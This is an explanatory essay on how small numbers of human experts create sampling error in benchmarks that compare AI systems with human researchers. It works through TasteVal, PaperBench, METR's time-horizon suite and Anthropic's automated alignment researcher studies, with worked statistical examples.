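# Sampling error from small numbers of human experts in comparisons of AI and human research ability

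## How human reference scores are made, and from how few people

To find out whether an AI system can do research as well as an expert, evaluators give both the same problem and compare the results. They can repeat the AI runs as often as their computing budget allows, but the human score comes from a few specialists, often one to three per problem. Specialists differ widely, so a different few would have produced a different score. The part of the score that depends on who happened to take part is sampling error. It adds uncertainty to any claim that a system "matches experts" or works at twice their level, whether or not anyone has estimated how large the error is.

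### The parts of a comparison

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a recent benchmark with a typical design, aims to measure one side of what researchers call taste, namely skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep its eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an example. The participant, a person or a model, is given about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must pick the 500 million that will train a small language model. The participant has 120 hours in which to use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip. The score is how well the trained model predicts unseen text in the nine languages. In every task, participants only describe experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes and runs the code. This removes most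 of the effect of differences in programming skill.

Each AI model attempted each task six times, and 24 human experts made 24 attempts in total, under the same two budgets and with the same coding agent. A baseliner is a person who attempts a task for such a comparison. The human reference is the number that evaluators compute from the baseliners' attempts and score the AI system against. In TasteVal, it is the best human attempt on each task.

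Other evaluators calculate the human reference score differently. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on replicating published machine-learning papers from scratch. People with doctoral training in the field attempted a few of the same papers, and the best of three human attempts on each was used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measured time instead of quality. It rated each task by the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully, so that one very slow person would not dominate the average. A model's result is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For seven long machine-learning tasks in the same collection, the paper instead fixed the time at eight hours and used the average score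 of people who had worked for about that long as the pass mark.

The human reference score can also be a by-product of the authors' own work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of AI agents an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as intended. The problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. Two of the authors had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best result was used as the human reference score.

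Readers almost always use these numbers to learn about a wider group, such as machine-learning researchers or software engineers with several years' experience, rather than about the individuals tested. The wider group is the target population, and the baseliners are a sample of it.

### Five statistical terms

One invented example illustrates all five. Suppose a research task is scored from 0 to 100, and the average score would be 50 if every qualified expert in the world attempted it. Nobody ever knows this average. A study recruits three of these experts, who score 46, 56 and 66.

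The three people sampled have a mean score of 56, while the whole target population would have a mean of 50, so the sampling error is +6. Sampling error doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. Here, three honestly chosen people happened to be a little better than average. But an AI system that scores 53 would fall below the study's human reference score despite being above the population mean.

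The standard deviation measures how far apart the individual scores lie. The three experts differ from their mean by −10, 0 and +10, and the squares of these differences add up to 200. Dividing by one less than the number of experts gives 100, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 10. When the scores come from experts attempting the same task, the standard deviation is called the expert spread. It can't be estimated from a single expert, because the formula then gives zero divided by zero.

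The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's sampling error. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With three experts and a standard deviation of 10 points, it is 10/√3, or about 5.8 points. With twelve experts and the same spread, it is about 2.9 points, so an evaluator has to recruit four times as many people to halve the standard error.

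A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If a hundred experts average 56 with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from 54 to 58. The 95% means that if many teams each recruited their own hundred experts and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. With only three experts, the interval must extend much further than two standard errors, because three scores give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

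The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores. If the scores are 46, 56 and 66, each round draws three of them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. One round might yield 46, 46 and 66, with a mean of 52.7, and the next might yield 56, 66 and 66, with a mean of 62.7. A computer repeats this a thousand times or more, and the spread of the means estimates how much the mean would vary across repeated studies. The method works well on large samples. With only three scores, the spread is 4.7, where the formula above gave 5.8, and no round can include an expert who scored below 46 or above 66.

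Anyone who runs a bootstrap must choose what to redraw, and published comparisons usually redraw the AI results. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate 95% intervals for their models' results from 1,000 rounds, each of which redraws the tasks and then the AI runs within each task. The best human performance on each task stays the same in every round, so the intervals don't include the variation that would come from using different experts. Starace and colleagues ran each model three times on each paper and report a standard error with the average, for instance 21.0% ± 0.8 for their best agent in the main set-up. They give no standard error for the human figure, which is 41.4% on a subset of three papers.

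### How many people stand behind published references

Anthropic, the AI company behind the weak-to-strong study, has since published a comparison with many more people, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Twenty-eight researchers contributed 30 written ideas for reducing faults such as deception and sycophancy in language models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner implemented the ideas themselves and scored them on the same tests as the AI agents' methods. The table compares this study with the other four.

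| Comparison | Source | People or attempts in total | Per task | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 experts, 8 tasks | at least 2, on average 3 | best attempt |
| PaperBench | Starace and colleagues | 8 participants, 4 papers | 3 attempts | best of the 3 |
| METR's time-horizon suite | Kwa and colleagues | 558 attempts on the longer tasks, 286 successful; 148 of 169 tasks baselined | 3 to 4 successes on a longer task with baselines | mostly the geometric mean time of successes |
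| Automated alignment researchers | Wen and colleagues | 2 authors, 1 problem | 1 reported best result | best tuned score |
| Follow-up on alignment failures | Chen and colleagues | 28 researchers, 30 ideas, 7 problems | 1 to 7 ideas | best idea |

The total number of experts in these studies makes the human samples look larger than they are, because a task's reference score depends only on the people who attempted that task. TasteVal has 24 experts, but only two or three per task. The same benchmark includes more than 900 AI runs.

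In PaperBench, eight people made twelve attempts, so at least some of them worked on more than one paper. Twelve attempts by eight people give less information about researchers in general than twelve attempts by twelve people would. Starace and colleagues graded the attempts after one week and extended only the best of the three on each paper, so the human results after that point come from one person per paper.

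METR's suite includes over 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of work, but 249 of those were on 66 very short tasks, which METR employees answered in seconds. On the longer tasks, the 286 successful attempts cover roughly 80 tasks, or three to four per task. (An appendix lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, apparently using a narrower count.) Another 21 tasks had no usable human time, so Kwa and colleagues estimated one for each, partly from trial runs that had not followed the baselining rules and partly from similar tasks. The error in these estimates comes from the researchers' judgement rather than from sampling in the ordinary sense, so it can't be gauged from the number of baseliners.

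The two authors in the weak-to-strong study produced a single reference score, so we can't calculate how much experts vary. The larger Anthropic study has the same difficulty on some of its seven problems, because its 30 ideas are spread unevenly across them: seven for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), six for deception, and only one for power seeking. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison because the researchers, unlike the AI agents, could not test and revise their ideas.

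### Why the numbers stay small

Few people qualify to set the human reference scores. Chen and colleagues accepted only researchers with at least a year of work in technical AI safety and a previous paper on one of the faults being studied. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted research experience directly related to each task, and found it among people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Because a specialist in one task is no use for another, the evaluators in effect had to recruit eight small groups.

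The attempts also take a long time, which limits how many people an evaluator can recruit. The median TasteVal expert worked 67 hours, after a paid literature review of 4 to 16 hours. PaperBench participants worked part-time over a window of up to four weeks.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of one expert run at $9,123, against $282 for a run by Opus 5.5, the best-performing model in their comparison. Both figures include computing and fees for the AI agents that assist, and the expert figure also includes pay at $119 an hour. At that rate, 67 hours of work cost about $8,000, so wages account for nearly all of the difference. The 24 expert runs together cost about $219,000. Adding one more expert on each of the eight tasks would cost about $73,000, while adding one more run of Opus 5.5 on each would cost less than $2,300. At these prices, almost any team will buy more AI runs, so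 only the AI side of the comparison becomes precise.

Other teams report a similar gap in hourly cost. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour and spent roughly $4 an hour running an agent. Wen and colleagues report that their agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing ($18,000 for 800 hours of work).

Nearly half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed and so yielded no completion time, which made each usable time cost more than the hourly rate suggests. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors put the spending on baselining alone at more than $150,000 and said the team made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Using a version of the square-root rule, the same author estimated that keeping only 32 of the 170 tasks would widen the error bars by a factor of about √(170/32),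 or 2.3. A team that adds a task to reduce one source of error has less money left to pay a fourth or fifth person to attempt the tasks it already has.

The pressure to use few people per task is growing, because better models need longer tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the best models could already solve almost all of the enlarged suite, and concluded that it needed still longer tasks. At TasteVal's rate of pay, one attempt at a task that takes a working month (167 hours) would cost about $20,000 in wages. Unless budgets grow as fast as the tasks, the already small number of people per task will fall.

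### Wei and colleagues' review, and what evaluators should report

These five comparisons are no more careless than most. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. They drew their standards from measurement theory and fields that have long compared groups of people, including psychology, economics and political science. They conclude in the lay summary that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy".

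Wei and colleagues single out two faults. Many studies compare AI systems with too few people, and some in effect give people and AI systems different tasks, which adding more people would not fix. More broadly, they hold that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure a difference in performance robustly, although researchers often use them to claim "super-human" results. Documentation matters because a small sample does limited harm if readers know its size and spread and can work out a standard error. When a study omits these facts, readers tend to treat the human reference score as exact.

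As a remedy, they propose a checklist that covers the design, execution and reporting of a human baseline. They used it to conduct their own review and offer it to researchers planning a baseline.

A separate standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), covers what AI developers should report about chemical and biological evaluations. Its items on human baselines are specific enough to apply to the comparisons above. A developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. The report should also give statistics of human performance, any differences between the human and AI tests, and the test conditions, including the resources participants could use. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

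TasteVal and PaperBench fall outside the subject of *STREAM (ChemBio)*, but they would meet a good part of the standard. Both report the number of participants, their backgrounds, and the rule on AI assistance. TasteVal forbade AI assistance for designing experiments and interpreting results, while PaperBench allowed it. The standard also requires developers to briefly justify a human summary score that is neither a mean nor the same measure as the AI system's. Each benchmark would need to add a sentence of justification, because its human reference is the best of a few attempts, while a model's result is an average over its runs.

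## Which experts a claim is about

Even full documentation of the human scores doesn't settle which experts a result is about. "The system beats experts" can mean that it beat the two or three people tested, beats the average expert, usually beats a randomly chosen expert, outscores a stated share of the field, or beats the best expert. The same evidence can be conclusive for one of these claims and give almost no support to another.

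### Five meanings of "beats experts"

Suppose exactly 100 people are qualified to attempt a certain research task, and we know how each would score. Thirty would score 30 points, thirty would score 40, thirty would score 60 and ten would score 90, so the mean is 48. An AI system scores 45 on every run. An evaluator who doesn't know all these scores recruits three of the experts, and they score 30, 40 and 40.

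| Claim | What must be true | In the example | System scoring 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the people tested | It scores higher than each baseliner | They score 30, 40 and 40 | True |
| Beats the average expert | It scores above the mean of the target population | The mean is 48 | False |
| Beats a randomly chosen expert more than half the time | Its probability of superiority is above 0.5 | The probability is 0.60 | True |
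| Reaches the 90th percentile | At least 90% of the target population score lower | 60% score lower | False |
| Beats the best expert | It scores above the highest score in the target population | The highest score is 90 | False |

The system beats most experts but not the average one, because the ten highest scorers raise the mean without changing the number of people who score below 45. The reverse can happen when a few people score very low. If ninety experts scored 50 and ten scored 0, the mean would be 45, and a system scoring 47 would beat the average expert but score lower than nine experts in ten.

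The system also benefited from luck in which three experts the evaluator recruited. In a random draw of three from the original 100, all three score below 45 about 21% of the time, and all three score above 45 about 6% of the time. So the same system could be reported as better or worse than every expert tested. In 46% of draws, the three average below 45, so nearly half of such studies would find that the system beats the human average, although it doesn't beat the average expert.

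The probability of superiority is the chance that a randomly chosen run of the system scores higher than a randomly chosen expert, with a tie counting as half a win. McGraw and Wong introduced it in 1992 for comparing any two groups. Ruscio and Gera (2013) argue that it compares well with the usual standardised difference between means, which outliers and unequal spreads can distort. The teaching note *CL* repeats McGraw and Wong's example of height. Young men average 69.7 inches with a standard deviation of 2.8, and young women average 64.3 with a standard deviation of 2.6. The difference between a random man and a random woman therefore averages 5.4 inches, with a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 2.6²), or 3.8. If both sets of heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the man is taller 92% of the time, so the probability of superiority is 0.92.

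For a system that always gets the same score, the probability of superiority is the share of experts it outscores. If its score varies between runs, the mean can also be misleading. A system that scores 95 on half its runs and 20 on the other half averages 57.5, well above the experts' average of 48. But it beats every expert on its good runs and none on its bad ones, so its probability of superiority is 0.5.

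In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a scheme that separates several of these claims. They would test AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning, and place each system within the distribution of scores from a large sample of people. They distinguish a system above the sample's median on all ten from one at the 99th percentile on all ten. In a footnote, they add a stronger test, matching the highest score in the sample, and warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

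Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended faculty, and random variation in the AI system's output. They don't list the choice of people, though they caution that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. This omission matters little with a large sample but would matter a great deal with three experts. Their target population, adults with at least an upper secondary education, is also much broader than the one in most research comparisons. A system at the 99th percentile of that group could still rank below most specialists on a task in their field.

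Jaffe and Sherburn set their reference equal to the best human attempt. A comparison with such a reference supports a claim only about the people tested, unless the evaluator has good reason to think that the best of two or three people is close to the best in the field.

### When sampling error can be ignored

One can reasonably argue that sampling error does not apply to these comparisons. If an evaluator sets out to compare a system with three named researchers and tests all three, the sampling error is zero by definition, because the result is not an estimate for any wider group. For example, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, testing it against a random sample of grandmasters would not have made the result about Kasparov any more certain.

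The argument is sound if the claim is only about how the people tested performed on that occasion. A prediction that the system would beat the same three people next month is less certain, because people's scores vary from one test to the next.

The argument fails for the other four claims because each depends on the scores of people who did not take part. The invented field's mean of 48 comes from 100 scores, and the evaluator has seen only three of them. The claim still depends on the other 97, even if the analysis leaves them out.

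The argument still has some force in a tiny field. If an evaluator picks *n* people at random from a field of *N*, the usual standard error of their mean is multiplied by √(1 − *n*/*N*). With three people out of 100 the factor is 0.98, which makes no practical difference. With three out of six it is 0.71, and with six out of six it is zero. So an evaluator could defend a very small sample by showing that hardly anyone else is qualified, but the claim would then have to be about those few specialists, not about "machine-learning researchers".

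Evaluators recruit baseliners through contacts and take whoever is available, so the baseliners are not a random sample and the textbook standard error doesn't strictly apply. This makes the comparison weaker, so it is no defence against concerns about sampling error. Berk and Freedman (2001) discuss how researchers generalise from a sample to a population in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*. As the title suggests, treating recruits as a random draw commits evaluators to a factual claim about how recruitment worked. If that claim is false, the human reference contains a bias as well as chance variation, and the standard error measures only the chance variation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to disclose any feature of recruitment likely to bias the sample, such as all the experts coming from a single research group.

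### Clark's fallacy, from words to people

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for treating a sample as though it were everything of interest. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment Clark used to explain the fallacy, which came from a 1964 paper by Coleman.

Two experimenters want to know whether people perform some task, such as spelling, better on nouns or on verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each picks nouns and verbs at random and tests many participants on them. One happens to pick easy nouns and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns, while the other happens to pick easy verbs and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results would hold up with new participants tested on the same words, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general.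 Recruiting more participants would only make each experimenter more confident in a false conclusion.

In statistical terms, both experimenters treated a random factor as fixed. *Linear mixed-effects models for within-participant psychology experiments* defines a factor as fixed when the experiment includes every level of interest, and as random when it includes only a sample of them. In an experiment with French, German and English speakers, language is fixed if the researchers care only about those three languages, and random if they want to generalise to all languages. Similarly, the human experts in an AI comparison are a fixed factor if the claim is about those particular people, and a random factor if it is about experts in general. The data are the same in both cases, so the right analysis depends on the wording of the claim.

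Psychologists before Clark already treated the participants in an experiment as a sample. Clark argued that words also have idiosyncrasies and need the same treatment, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. TasteVal has the opposite gap, because Jaffe and Sherburn redraw the tasks in their bootstrap but keep the people fixed. To support a claim about experts in general on research tasks in general, an analysis would need to treat both the people and the tasks as samples. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* makes the same point about participants and stimuli in psychology.

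Measuring the same individuals repeatedly does not make up for having too few of them. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a pet-food maker who, each day for 28 days, offers a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. The 56 meals favour the second recipe, and a simple test gives a *p*-value of 0.09 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the recipes were equally popular). But only seven cats took part, and a cat that dislikes the first recipe will leave it every time, so its later meals add little information about other cats. Likewise, an evaluator who rescores the same two researchers' work fifty times learns more about those two but almost nothing about other researchers.

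In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments and found that tests which allow for only one of the two samples can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A test with an intended rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of at least 50%.

Ordinary error bars miss this problem because they cover only what the researchers varied. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often a word appeared in a list of 20 words. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, and the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. When they worded the question slightly differently, it was right 76.2% of the time. The first 500 trials each used a new list but the same wording, so the margin of error didn't account for the effect of wording.

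Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply to Clark by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who pointed out that experimenters often don't pick their words at random, and that carefully matching the words in the two conditions removes much of the bias. If the nouns and verbs are equally common and equally long, an accidental difference in difficulty is less likely. This reply seems unlikely to help an evaluator of AI systems, who has no second group of people to match with the first.

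### Two authors against nine agents

Anthropic's weak-to-strong study makes a good test of these distinctions, because the gap between the AI and human results is enormous and the human sample could hardly be smaller. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher and a model about eight times its size as the student. In the main experiment, the teacher judged which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and the student had to learn from those judgements. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

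(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (performance of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's performance)

A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had seen the correct answers.

The two authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods. One trains the student on all the teacher's labels, and another uses only the labels the teacher is confident about. A third draws out what the student already knows without using labels, and the fourth trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. The best of the four scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, each starting from a different, deliberately vague idea, and shared findings on a forum. After 800 combined hours, their best method scored 0.97.

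Wen and colleagues report two kinds of error bar. They give standard errors for the scores of the hand-tuned methods but don't state what they repeated to obtain them. Their chart of how varied the agents' ideas were has 90% bootstrap bands, made by resampling the agents. Neither kind can include variation between human teams, because there was only one team.

The authors conclude that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research is already practical. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's account for a wider audience, describes the people more exactly, as "two of our researchers". It also cautions that the result doesn't make AI models general-purpose alignment scientists, since most problems in the field lack a single objective score. That caution limits the claim to certain problems without limiting it to certain people.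 The Decoder's headline, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, refers to human researchers in general, and only the body of the article mentions that there were two.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, whom *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences* quotes at length, holds that a verbal claim and the statistics behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. Here the statistics refer to one pair's work. They fully support the claim that the agents beat this pair's best result, but not a claim about human researchers in general. (The conclusion about practicality is less exposed, because a score of 0.97 is close to the maximum whatever other people would have achieved.)

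### How large the spread would have to be

We can still estimate how much teams would have to differ for chance to explain the gap. We can treat the pair as one team drawn at random from all those who might have spent the same seven days on the problem. If the agents are no better than the average team, the average team scores at least 0.97, and the study drew one at least 0.74 below average. If team scores are normally distributed, a draw that low has at least a 2.5% chance only if the standard deviation between teams is at least 0.74/1.96, or about 0.38. That is more than a third of the distance between learning nothing beyond the teacher and learning everything.

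A spread that large is impossible if the maximum score is 1, because a normal distribution with a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.38 would put nearly half of all teams above 1. We can instead use the maximum to limit how often a team scores 0.23 or less, without assuming a normal distribution. If the average is at least 0.97, teams fall short of 1 by at most 0.03 on average. A team that scores 0.23 falls short by 0.77. If more than 0.03/0.77 of the teams, or 3.9%, scored that low, they alone would push the average shortfall above 0.03. So with that average, a study would draw a team this weak less than 4% of the time, whatever the distribution. The claim that the agents beat the average team holds even with a sample of one, as long as the pair was a fair draw.

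One human team's score can't establish that the agents would usually beat a randomly chosen team. Suppose half of all teams would find a good idea and score 0.98, above the agents, while the other half would get stuck at 0.23. The agents would then beat a random team only half the time, but the study would have had an even chance of drawing a team that got stuck. A wider gap wouldn't help, because one low score shows only that some teams score low. To rule out an even split like this at the usual 5% level without assuming a particular distribution, Anthropic would have needed at least five independent teams, all scoring below the agents. A claim about a high percentile would take many more.

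Teams confined to the four existing methods would probably all get similar scores, but teams free to invent their own might show such a split. The four methods came from earlier papers, so the human result draws on the ideas of more people than the two who did the tuning, and Wen and colleagues report that most of the baselines scored only around 0.2. The agents did much worse when nobody assigned them different starting ideas, because they soon converged on similar approaches, which suggests that success on this problem depends heavily on which idea a team tries. I expect the same is true of people, though the study has no evidence on it.

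The main result is also the most favourable to the agents. Anthropic reports that agents without assigned starting ideas reached almost three times the human score, and that the best method scored 0.47 when the researchers transferred it to a coding dataset, about double the human score there. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation between teams at which chance could explain each gap, calculated as before.

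| Result | Agents | Human reference | Gap | Spread needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat data, different starting ideas | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Chat data, no assigned ideas | almost 0.7 | 0.23 | about 0.45 | about 0.23 |
| Coding data, method transferred from chat | 0.47 | about 0.23 | about 0.24 | about 0.12 |

On the coding data, a modest difference between teams would be enough. The argument from the maximum score doesn't help there either, since the average could be 0.47 even if more than two thirds of all teams scored 0.23 or less.

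### Differences that more teams would not remove

These calculations take the study's conditions as given, but these were far from equal for the humans and the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The authors tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also received the authors' baseline code, so they could start where the authors had stopped. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set. A validation set is data used to choose between methods, and the winner's score on it tends to overstate how well that method performs.

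If Anthropic had recruited a hundred pairs of researchers instead of one, the standard error would be a tenth as large. We would then know quite precisely what the average pair achieves by tuning these four methods for a week, but not what a pair could achieve in 800 hours, with freedom to invent and another team's code to build on. Giving the original pair those 800 hours would correct the imbalance in effort, but the human sample would still be one team.

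## How much experts differ on the same task

Whether chance could explain a gap between an AI system and a human reference depends on how much experts differ from one another. The best evidence comes from timed programming work, where one qualified person often takes twice as long as another on the same task. Much less is known about how much experts differ in research quality, mostly because evaluators rarely publish individual human scores.

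### What goes into one score

A simple model splits an expert's score on one attempt into four parts:

*Y* = *m* + *s* + *f* + *e*

- *Y* is the score.
- *m* is the average that the whole target population would get on this task, so a harder task has a lower *m*.
- *s* is general skill, meaning how far the expert tends to score above or below that average on tasks of this type.
- *f* is fit, an extra advantage or handicap on this particular task.
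- *e* is luck, which covers everything that would change if the same expert could attempt the task again with no memory of the first attempt.

Across the target population, *s*, *f* and *e* each average zero. In the invented task with a population average of 50, the expert who scored 56 might be 8 points better than average in general, lose 5 points for never having used the software library involved, and gain 3 because their first idea happened to work.

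If skill, fit and luck are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

(expert spread)² = variance of *s* + variance of *f* + variance of *e*

The difficulty of a task cancels out when comparing experts on that task, because it is the same for everyone. For completion times, the model works better with the logarithm of the time, since people tend to differ by ratios. Someone who takes twice as long as average would need two hours for a one-hour task and 16 hours for an eight-hour task.

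How well an expert's background fits a task can have a very large effect on how long the task takes. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the people who maintain it and outside baseliners. On the four issues with both times, the baseliners took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a baseliner 81. The baseliners were skilled professionals, but they often didn't know the tools the repository used. Testing more baseliners would not have closed this gap, because the maintainers belong to a different target population.

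Evaluators sometimes deliberately match experts to tasks that suit them. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues assigned participants to the papers each participant felt most confident about replicating. The human baseline therefore reflects researchers who were well matched to their papers, and a randomly chosen machine-learning PhD would probably do worse.

Chance affects the grading as well as the work. When several maintainers graded the same solutions to METR's repository issues, their scores correlated at 88–91%, while scores given by contractors correlated at only 50–60%. A contractor's solution could therefore have received quite a different score if another contractor had graded it.

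Evaluators can measure luck directly in AI systems, because every run of a model has the same skill and fit. In PaperBench, o1 (an old OpenAI model) scored 0%, 21% and 29% in three attempts at the same paper. Across all 20 papers, the pooled standard deviation between its runs on the same paper was about 7 percentage points, and its average score was 24%. Luck could affect human scores more or less than this, but evaluators can't measure it the same way because people remember their first attempt.

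### Why one attempt cannot separate skill from luck

The three experts who scored 46, 56 and 66 on the invented task might differ only in skill, in which case each would get the same score again, or only in luck, in which case a second round could reverse their order. We can't tell which from one score per expert, because each score combines the effects of skill and luck.

An evaluator needs the same people to repeat the same task in order to isolate the effect of luck. The same people must also attempt several different tasks so that the evaluator can separate general skill from fit with a particular task.

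When only one person attempts each task, differences between people can't be separated from differences in task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had baseliners try four software fixes that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The 84-minute fix may have been harder than it looked, or the person who did it may have been slow, poorly matched to the task or unlucky.

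If the human reference is a simple average of one attempt per expert, its standard error depends only on the total spread across experts and the number of experts.

The mixture does matter when an evaluator has money for more attempts and must choose between asking the same people again and recruiting new ones. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, analysed four datasets in which developers solved the same programming tasks, 21 in total. About 30% of the variance in productivity was within developers rather than from lasting differences between them. This 30% probably includes how well each developer suited a particular task as well as luck, since developers rarely solve the same task twice.

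Suppose three experts have made one attempt each, expert scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck accounts for 30% of the variance. The standard error is then 5.8 points. A second attempt by each expert would reduce it to √(70/3 + 30/6), or 5.3, while adding three new experts would reduce it to 4.1. Adding experts would still be better if luck accounted for 70% of the variance, because second attempts would then reduce the standard error to 4.7.

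Percentile claims also depend on the mixture. Suppose an AI system always scores 11 points above the human mean, and human scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation of 10. The system beats 86% of single attempts. If every expert attempted the task many times, the standard deviation of their personal averages would be only √70, or 8.4 points. The system would beat 91% of those averages, which would put it above the 90th percentile of experts, though not of single attempts.

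When the same experts work on several tasks, differences in their general skill cause errors that averaging across tasks doesn't cancel out. For example, an unusually good expert who attempts five tasks raises the human reference on all five.

### METR's estimate for completion times

In March 2026, METR estimated how much the human times in its task suite vary. The analysis treats the time of each successful attempt as the task's true length multiplied by random noise:

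log(time) = log(true length) + noise

The noise is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation on every task. Completion times are then lognormally distributed, so a baseliner is as likely to take twice the true length as half of it. The true length is in effect the geometric mean time of an unlimited number of successful baseliners from the same pool. The noise combines skill, fit and luck, which METR did not try to separate.

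METR estimated the noise in people's times from tasks that more than one person had completed. The standard deviation was 0.78 in natural log units, or a factor of 2.2. About 80% of attempts therefore fall within a factor of 2.7 (which METR rounds to three) of the task's true length. Under this model, two people drawn at random have an even chance of differing by more than a factor of 2.1 on the same task, and a one-in-ten chance of differing by more than a factor of six.

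When human times are missing, METR uses researchers' estimates instead. It also checked such estimates on tasks that a researcher had estimated before baseliners completed them. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural log units, which implies that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of about four of the baseliners' times.

The geometric mean of several times comes from averaging their logarithms, so the square-root rule for standard errors applies to the logarithms. The last column below applies each 80% range to a task with a true length of eight hours.

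| Basis for the human time | Standard deviation (log time) | 80% fall within a factor of | Range for an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 2.1 to 31 hours |
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 | 2.9 to 22 hours |
| Two successful attempts | 0.55 | 2.0 | 3.9 to 16 hours |
| Four successful attempts | 0.39 | 1.6 | 4.9 to 13 hours |

Even with four people, the recorded time for one task in five would be off by a factor of more than 1.6. METR calls this "quite a lot of noise" and warns that it probably also distorts the results for AI systems.

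The longest tasks have the weakest human data. In a comment under *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same suite, a statistician who works with METR wrote that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from baseliners. The statistician also recalled hearing that, on some of the tasks with both baseliner times and researchers' estimates, only 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the baseliners' average. That second-hand figure would imply a standard deviation of about 1.3, even larger than METR's 1.05.

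The 0.78 may be too low, because it comes only from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues report that baseliners often succeeded less than half the time on longer tasks, and that the payment scheme encouraged them to give up early on tasks they found difficult. The data are therefore likely to be missing people who would have been very slow. METR (2026) notes that the measured lengths would increase if a failed attempt of several hours were treated as evidence that the task takes longer than that. It left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

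The estimate also applies only to METR's pool of baseliners. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs would need less time because they would know more of the context. More attempts from the same pool would reduce the noise but would not remove these differences.

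### Heavier tails than the lognormal

METR found that the lognormal model fitted its data reasonably well. In a forum comment, a data-science student who refitted the individual human times reported more extreme values than the model predicts.

The student measured how far the logarithm of each time lay from the average for its task. These differences had an excess kurtosis of 8.2, compared with zero for a normal distribution, which means that more of the variation came from extreme values. They were also skewed to the right, so very slow attempts were more common than equally extreme fast ones.

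The student then compared how well three models predicted times left out of the fitting, using a score where values closer to zero are better. A Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails, was clearly the best at −1,097.5. The lognormal scored −1,164.9, and the Weibull, another common model for durations, scored −1,219.3.

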